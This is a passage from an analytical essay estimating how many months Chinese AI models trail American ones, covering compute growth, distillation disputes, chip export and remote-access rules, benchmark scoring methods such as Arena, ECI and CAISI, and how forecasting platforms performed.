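- Epoch AI's essay on software progress has a best guess of tenfold once post-training (the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks) counts too, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also arrives at a median of about tenfold, from cases that run from 2-fold to 400-fold. Its authors consider the method quite unreliable.

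Fivefold growth in training compute and threefold growth in efficiency give g = 15, as in the first example. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter rises only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can grow faster than that only while laboratories take a larger share of the chips or train for longer. The table shows the lag in months for several combinations.

| Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 16 |
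|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (training compute only) | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| 7.5× (chip sales 2.5×, efficiency 3×) | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| 15× (training compute 5×, efficiency 3×) | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 50× (training compute 5×, efficiency 10×) | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Epoch AI's measured average of seven months fits both k = 5 with 15-fold annual growth and k = 10 with 50-fold growth, so it can't be used to determine which inputs are right. IFP's estimate of 13 months corresponds to its ratio of sixteen and growth of about 13-fold. For a ratio of sixteen to give seven months, effective compute would have to grow more than a hundredfold a year, or the follower would need help that the formula leaves out.

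The formula assumes that both sides benefit equally from better algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments and literature survey accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, and they traced most of the rest to algorithms that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, described by Epoch AI, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A follower with smaller training runs would therefore gain less from the same method, and its lag would be longer. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and frontier runs now exceed 10^26.

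Copying helps followers catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, looks at the model that used the least training compute to reach each level of ability after another model had reached it. By this measure, the training compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year, much faster than most estimates for the frontier. At 16-fold, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need a year to reach the leader's present level without buying more chips. At 60-fold, it would need eight months. The range is rough because the author weighted the ability levels subjectively.

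How companies use their compute also matters. Qian cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training, which builds a model's basic abilities, will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training will rise from about 5% to 55%. Most efficiency estimates concern pre-training, so they cover a shrinking share of compute use. Companies also need chips to serve customers. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that Moonshot apologised for how slowly Kimi K2 ran, although the model scored well.

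### How a follower makes up for fewer chips

Followers can use methods that others publish. Chan's examples are Chinese companies. DeepSeek developed sparse attention, which lets a model process long texts with less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI leads do not last because AI is software and software spreads. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The spread of methods helps explain why the gap is short, but not why it has stayed open. It has probably stayed open partly because the leading American laboratories keep their newest methods to themselves.

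Falling costs also help a follower, who can reach a given level of capability for much less than the leader spent. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Meanwhile, the cost of training a frontier model, which the leader pays to reach a new level, rises about 3.5-fold a year.

Chinese companies have also obtained American chips despite the export controls. Renting them abroad was legal until November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described data centre investments of more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and noted that Chinese customers had reserved much of this compute on contracts of five to seven years. Smuggling was harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China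 through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Counts that omit rented and smuggled chips, such as the Chinese totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, overstate the disadvantage of Chinese laboratories.

Distillation saves compute because the new model learns from a stronger model's answers instead of learning everything from raw data. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Developers often distil their own models, but the dispute between American and Chinese companies is about using a competitor's model without permission.

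### The accusations of 2026

By April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all described distillation campaigns against their models, and Anthropic had named DeepSeek as one of the labs responsible. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an American model and of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. The technology site Gear Live noted that no court or other forum had tested this allegation.

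Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

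Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3, telling China's National Business Daily in July that the improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can train on a rival's answers and still make most of its progress through its own engineering. The American companies can see who uses their models, but they also profit if governments restrict their competitors. Chan thinks the campaigns are serious but do not fully explain Chinese progress, and points to published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise.

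In November, an anonymous source told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason GLM-5.5, Z.ai's next flagship, was delayed. If so, Z.ai had been relying on distillation to some extent.

### Export controls and the rule on renting chips

The United States began restricting advanced AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, for the sake of military advantage. In the lag formula, the controls are meant to raise k. They cannot do so immediately because Chinese companies keep the chips they already have, but the effect grows as each new generation reaches American laboratories first.

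In December 2024, before R1's release, The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* (2024) reported that experts considered leading Chinese models on a par with American ones. This is weak evidence that US chip controls had failed, because nobody knows how good the models would have been with unlimited chips. American policy was also inconsistent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusing licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. Beijing then limited the impact of this change by effectively blocking imports of the Nvidia H200, which Washington had approved.

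The controls originally covered chips but not remote use of them. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A new rule, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent more computing power than about 760 H100s provide, a tiny cluster by frontier standards. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold must get permission by 17 February 2027.

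ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute suitable for training top models, roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It forecasts that the rule restricting these rentals will add about six months to the American lead in compute. The biggest unknown is how much renting the rule will stop. Each additional 10 percentage points stopped delays China's compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

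There are several ways around the rule. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, which could matter a great deal to ByteDance. It also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. Middlemen have already passed restricted chips to Chinese firms, and ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

### Forecasts of a nine-month gap

The six months are a delay in compute, and ChinaTalk warns that the delay in capability is likely to be smaller. The lag formula can be used to estimate it roughly. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in six months. Raising k by that factor at g = 15 adds two months to the lag, which would bring Epoch AI's seven-month average to nine months.

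Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also forecast in late November that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, from between three and six. It attributes this to the new rule and the crackdown on distillation. It gives no calculation, and its starting range is again Mozilla's, which measures the gap between open and closed models.

Chan told VOA that blocking distillation soon slows the smaller updates between flagship models, because it affects post-training. Cutting off rented compute takes longer to show an effect, because it affects the huge pre-training runs behind the flagships.

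The companies also expect delays. GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, was due in November 2026 and may now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. That would make it less likely that China matches Claude Fable 5 by the end of 2026, as Z.ai's founder forecast in June, unless another laboratory does it. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas compute, and a source expected Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down.

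Longer intervals between releases would by themselves make the gap swing more. Just before a launch, the backward-looking gap can be six months wider with yearly launches than with launches every six months. A forecast of a nine-month gap is therefore hard to check unless the forecaster says whether it means the average, the widest point or the gap on the day after a Chinese release.

The effect will also vary between companies. Hindustan Times expects Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to cope better because they have other income and stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax must keep releasing models to raise money. Moonshot is already looking for compute in Europe.

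### The case that controls speed China up

Critics of export controls on chips argue that scarcity has made Chinese laboratories more efficient and will give China its own chip industry. Chan supports selective controls but accepts much of this argument. He told Congress that Chinese laboratories worked on efficiency largely out of necessity. They use designs that activate only part of a model for each word, and they store a model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs on fewer chips. American laboratories are also working on efficiency, so efficiency alone will not close the gap unless Chinese laboratories improve faster.

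Chan expects the controls to slow China in the near term and perhaps to speed up its chipmaking later. Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90% of that market before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, told AFP that the new restrictions could be "an accelerator" for domestic chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times). The bank UBS thinks domestic firms could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028.

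Forecasts of output are much less favourable to China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei had to use only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Reaching UBS's 90% would not show that China was catching up, because domestic firms' share of the Chinese market also rises when imports stop, even if China ends up with fewer chips.

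## How test scores are turned into a gap in months

In April 2026, Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), called the performance gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed". On 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that the best Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported, based on CAISI's chart, that the gap was widening. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported both Stanford's finding and an estimate of six to nine months from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar.

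Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of units and tests. Stanford reported the difference in users' votes as a percentage, while CAISI reported the difference in success on difficult tasks as a length of time. Stanford's scores convert to a gap of about five months.

### Stanford's percentage

Stanford takes its figure from Arena, which turns its users' votes into scores similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of the votes between them is

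1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means ten votes to one.

In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). Stanford's previous report put the American lead at 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 had 1,464, a lead of 39 points or 2.7%. By the formula, users would prefer Opus 4.6 about 56 times out of 100. The best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, so the contest seems close as far as chat users can tell.

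A percentage is a poor way to express the American lead on Arena, because an Elo-type score has no natural zero and only differences between scores are meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the American lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%, even though users' votes had not changed. The same calculation gives an American lead of 58% on CAISI's scores, which use the same type of scale.

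The series is also less stable than its figures, given to one decimal place, suggest. The 2026 report revises the February 2025 lead from 1.7% to 0.4%, with DeepSeek R1 five points behind OpenAI's o1. Arena recalculates its scores as votes come in, which may explain the change. The revision is about half the size of the gap Stanford reported for March 2026.

Stanford HAI doesn't give the gap in months, but we can estimate it roughly from its scores. The best American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or 98 points in 13 months. At a steady rate, it would have passed Dola-Seed's 1,464 around October 2025, five months before Dola-Seed's score was recorded. The score actually rose in steps, so the gap could be a month or two shorter or longer.

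Companies can also prepare for Arena. Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford, argue that developers can test or swap model variants without a public record, and found that training on Arena-style conversations improves results on Arena-type tests. In 2025, critics accused Meta of tuning special variants of its Llama 4 model for leaderboards, which Meta disputed. The press seldom reported these caveats. Business Today (2026) wrote that the gap American policymakers had counted on as a strategic buffer had effectively closed, but a narrow margin in chat votes is weak evidence about strategy.

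### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a method from school testing. A pupil who scores 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who scores 80% on an easy exam. If enough other pupils have taken both exams, a statistician can estimate the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the pupils together. The ECI applies this method with models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams.

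As scaling01 explains, the ECI gives each benchmark two numbers. The difficulty, b, is the ability a model needs to score 50%. The slope, a, is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model with ability θ (theta) should then score

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores in Epoch AI's database. A model can be placed on the scale without a score on every benchmark, and nobody has to set the benchmark weights by hand, although someone still decides which benchmarks to include. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 has 130 points and GPT-5 from August 2025 has 150.

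Epoch AI converts points to months by calculating a gap for each day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese score on that day and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The daily gaps average seven months. The widest was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 from March 2023, and the narrowest was four months.

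The one-point allowance can change the gap by months. In late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3 points and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had 146.8. The difference of about 1.5 points was larger than the allowance, so o3 counted as better, and the gap was eight months by mid-December. With an allowance of 1.5 points, the two models would have counted as equal. The gap would then have been five months, counted from July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 reached 147.4. Epoch AI's margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which is too wide to determine which gap is right.

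Epoch AI used a more lenient rule to compare open and closed models. It recalculated the scale many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this rule, the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher would raise the average to six months. The gap in points averaged 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so the same scores can also reasonably be read as a gap of about eight months.

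### CAISI's model and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI uses a simpler version of item response theory, in which tasks differ only in difficulty. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ (delta), the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ).

Epoch AI uses each benchmark's overall score, whereas CAISI uses results on individual tasks. CAISI's formula sets a model's odds of solving a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, equal to e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The ratio between two models' odds is therefore the same for every task. CAISI scales the results so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

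In the May 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, and about 60% of those that V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving.

These are the results behind the scores, with Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison. The tests on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 most are at the top:

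| Benchmark | Domain | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (non-public) | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
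| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| CAISI score | All | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

Most of these differences look much smaller than fourteenfold. On CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges, scores of 71% and 32% amount to a fivefold difference in odds. The difference in total scores is smaller because both models solve the easiest tasks and neither solves the hardest. The fourteenfold figure applies to each task separately and assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. That assumption fits V4 Pro badly, because V4 Pro nearly equals GPT-5.5 in mathematics but is far behind in hacking.

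CAISI got its figure of eight months by matching V4 Pro to an American model with similar results, GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI's table shows how both claims could be made honestly. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, all in science or mathematics. It trailed by 14 to 17 percentage points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A developer that reported mainly the four tests V4 Pro won would conclude it was two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so its figure is better evidence of general ability.

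The claim that the gap was widening has less support. The Decoder took it from CAISI's chart and noted that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly constant gap over the same period. In its text, CAISI wrote only that the American frontier tended to lead by roughly eight months.

### Three ways to read months off uneven releases

When a follower's score falls between those of two of the leader's models, analysts have to decide which one to count from. scaling01 describes three options: count from the next frontier model above the follower, count from the next one below it, or draw trend lines through both countries' models.

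For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points. American models reached that level between October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro had about 150 points, and November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro had 153.5. The gap is therefore at least five months, counting from Gemini 3 Pro, and at most six and a half, counting from GPT-5 Pro.

Epoch AI's daily count in effect uses the model above, because it stops on the day a better American model appears. Its allowances for near-ties shorten the gap further. For both reasons, its figures tend to be low for any given pair of scores.

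The third method is to fit a line to each country's record-setting models and measure the time between the lines. Scaling01 prefers it because it treats both countries alike and shows whether the gap is growing. But the result depends on the type of line, and a line can hide a sudden change in either country's progress. CAISI fits straight lines only to models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, because o1 was the first frontier model to reason before answering. Starting earlier would probably give different slopes and a different gap.

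### Five estimates for GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and two government bodies soon tested it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability and hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. These reports and Z.ai's own claim give five estimates of how far behind the model was.

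| Tester | Tests | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 (April and May 2026) | 2 months or less |
| CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | All domains | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

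AISI's short tasks test separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. The longer tests are simulated company networks that a model must attack without help. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

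AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because the model lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same pattern. It was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even at release.

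Open models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's internal tests, so a gap of 4 to 7 months is an improvement. AISI cautioned against projecting it forward. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps. AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, and it draws no conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

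CAISI's estimate of the overall gap fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. However, the July tests left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. Some of the two-month drop may therefore come from the change in tests rather than from Chinese progress.

### What distorts the scores

When the best models all get nearly full marks on a test, their scores no longer show which is stronger. This was true of CAISI's mathematics tests by July 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025 and the much stronger Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. A simple average would count such a result as evidence that the models were equal. Item response theory gives it little weight, because a task's information about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task.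 That is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.03 for one it solves 97% of the time, so the harder tasks largely determine the score.

Developers can also train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, when the questions leak into the training data. In the May evaluation, V4 Pro was 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of software repairs, and 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Epoch AI also finds that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and suggests that developers of open models tune them harder for public tests. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap is too small.

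Task length is another possible explanation for the PortBench result. Rewriting a whole program in another programming language, as PortBench requires, may need more sustained work than fixing one fault. AISI's results on simulated networks also suggest that Chinese models struggle more with long tasks. A tester would need public and private versions of the same kind of task to separate the two explanations.

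The size of the gap depends on the mix of subjects tested, because Chinese models are closer to American ones in some subjects than in others. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and found it the most capable Chinese model at that time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, a mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5, but averaged 3 percentage points behind GPT-5 across CAISI's two mathematics tests. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, it scored 40.0% compared with GPT-5's 73.5%, and it averaged 24 points behind across the two hacking tests.

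Every overall score depends on how its tests are weighted. CAISI gives its five domains equal weight. In V4 Pro's results, hacking and abstract reasoning had one test each, so CTF-Archive and ARC-AGI-2 each counted for a fifth of the total, while three mathematics contests shared another fifth. Relying on few tests also makes a score less precise. K3's score in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

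Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand, and scaling01 calculated in July 2026 that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the total. Scaling01's trend lines for the two countries met in late 2027 on that index and never met on the ECI. A forecaster could therefore predict that China would or would not take the lead, depending only on which index they used.

Unreleased models affect the dates more than the scores. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, and Epoch AI counts from the release. Counting from the announcement would have made the gap in December 2025 twelve months instead of eight, if the announced version was as good as the released one. An unreleased model lengthens the backward-looking gap only if it reached the follower's level before any public model did. Keeping Mythos Preview secret, for instance, would not have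 changed GLM-5.2's six-month gap, because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of GLM-5.2.

### The criticism that CAISI is an interested party

The Decoder wrote that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own, and there are grounds for suspicion. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In that announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." NIST described CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI is also the American AI industry's main contact point in the government.

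CAISI replies that it fixed its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance and did not select them by their results. It gave all the models the same budgets and supporting software on agentic tasks. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to rule out errors in the set-up.

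This answers the charge that CAISI picked favourable results afterwards. CAISI could still have chosen, from the start, subjects in which American models are strong, and outsiders cannot check its private tests. Hacking and software engineering are natural priorities for a government concerned with security, and they are also where Chinese models trail most.

However, CAISI has also published results that do not suit an American agenda. In September 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model at the time for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

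Epoch AI provides the best outside check on CAISI's estimate, because it is not a government body and uses mostly public tests. Its average gap of seven months since 2023 is close to CAISI's eight. AISI's tests also support CAISI's estimate, but they are a weaker check because AISI works with CAISI and measured only hacking. If CAISI's choice of tests favours American models, the bias is probably a month or two, which is too small to explain the difference between CAISI's eight months and DeepSeek's two.

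### Estimates from autumn 2026

Mozilla's September 2026 estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months uses data from METR, a research nonprofit. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla calculated that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, so its interest is the opposite of CAISI's.

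In October, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea estimated a much smaller gap using LiveBench, which scores models on questions and puzzles. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the American lead fell from 15% earlier in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4.

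LiveBench scores have a real zero, so a percentage gap makes more sense there than on Arena, but its size still depends on whether one counts points earned or points missed. DeepSeek's model earned 3% fewer points than Anthropic's and missed 14% more (18.9 against 16.6). Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and Lea cautioned that such rankings change.

Figures like these help explain why, as Qian noted in December, people kept saying that China was catching up even though evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models months behind. A fall from 15% to 3% sounds like catching up, but it doesn't show how many months of the gap remain.

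The gap on hacking was no smaller in autumn than in summer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's data analysis for Epoch AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on a version of the ECI that covers only hacking. Closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier. In November, Tom's Hardware cited this as a gap in overall intelligence, which Barry's index does not measure. AISI and CAISI had put GLM-5.2 four months behind on most of their hacking tests, but they used different tasks, so the two estimates do not reliably show a trend.

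The most recent overall scores favour the United States more clearly. At the start of September, by Mozilla's count, the best open model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. In late November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind. In between, Artificial Analysis added some tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as a measure of how often a model makes things up. American companies also released several stronger models that autumn. The published scores do not show how much of the 15-point increase came from the new tests and how much from the new models.

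## How forecasting platforms and prediction markets did

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets produce probabilities, so their forecasts can be scored exactly, unlike those of Schmidt, Toner and most other experts, who gave none. On a market, traders buy a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of eight cents implies a chance of about 8%. Crowds on both have been right so far that no Chinese model would take first place overall, but they were slower to expect one to come close.

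### The RAND question on Arena's top three

The clearest case comes from a forecasting platform run by the think tank RAND. On the question *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024), which opened on 7 October 2024, forecasters estimated the chance that a Chinese organisation's model would rank in the top three of Arena's overall leaderboard within a year. An organisation counted as Chinese if it had its headquarters in mainland China, did most of its LLM work there or had at least half its ownership there. The question drew 231 forecasts from 88 people, while the platform's averages for a question's first six months are 168 forecasts and 57 people.

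The crowd's forecast was 24% on 22 November, about four points lower than at the end of October, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024). Schmidt changed his mind about China that same month, while the crowd moved in the opposite direction. Individual forecasts varied widely, and RAND Forecasting Initiative records one forecaster at 4%. The crowd's final forecast was 30%. DeepSeek R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025, three days after its release, and the question resolved "yes".

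The platform's version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every answer, so a yes-or-no question scores between 0 (certain and right) and 2 (certain and wrong). The final forecast gave 30% to "yes" and 70% to "no", so its score was

(0.30 − 1)² + (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98.

Someone who knew nothing and put 50% on each answer would have scored 0.50. The November forecast of 24% scores 1.16, and the lone forecast of 4% scores 1.84. Such platforms average the score over the days a question is open, so the crowd's score for the whole autumn was probably a little worse than 0.98.

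### Why one miss at 30% is weak evidence

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Each of these forecasts scores 0.98 if the event happens and 0.18 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The forecaster's average is about 0.42, better than the 0.50 of someone who always answers 50%. More generally, if the true chance is p, a 30% forecast has an expected score of 0.18 + 0.8p, which is below 0.50 whenever p is less than 40%.

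Nobody can tell from one outcome whether the true chance was 30% or something higher. If forecasters gave about 20 independent questions a 30% chance each, and were well calibrated, the share that came true would typically fall within 10 percentage points of 30%, so 50% would start to look like poor calibration. No platform has asked nearly that many independent questions about Chinese models.

Early results are also misleading, because a question about whether something will happen within a year can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. In January 2025, any one-year question from the previous autumn that had already resolved would have resolved "yes", so the crowd would have looked too cautious even if it was perfectly calibrated.

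### Metaculus on Chinese laboratories

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 136 forecasters gave "yes" an 83% chance on the question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). The question opened on 30 May 2023, within weeks of the *Foreign Affairs* article that put China years behind in LLMs, and resolved "yes" on 28 May 2024. The forecast's two-answer Brier score is 0.06, which is very good.

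The question set a low bar, though. A companion question, Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model with at least* (2023), opened and resolved on the same dates and used a threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. The frontier lab question probably used the same threshold. If so, a "yes" meant that a Chinese laboratory had used about a tenth of the compute of a 14-month-old model. The forecasters could be right about this while the *Foreign Affairs* article was right that Chinese models were far behind at the time.

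In Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), forecasters estimated how long a Chinese developer would take to match a Western training run of 10^26 operations, about five times as many as GPT-4's. Their median was 11.6 months, and half of the probability lay between 6.6 and 16.1 months. The lag formula gives almost the same answer, 12 months, for a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute when training compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months is shorter, but it measures capability, and better algorithms can close a capability gap sooner than a compute gap. Metaculus stopped taking forecasts in January 2025 and has scheduled the question's resolution for January 2030.

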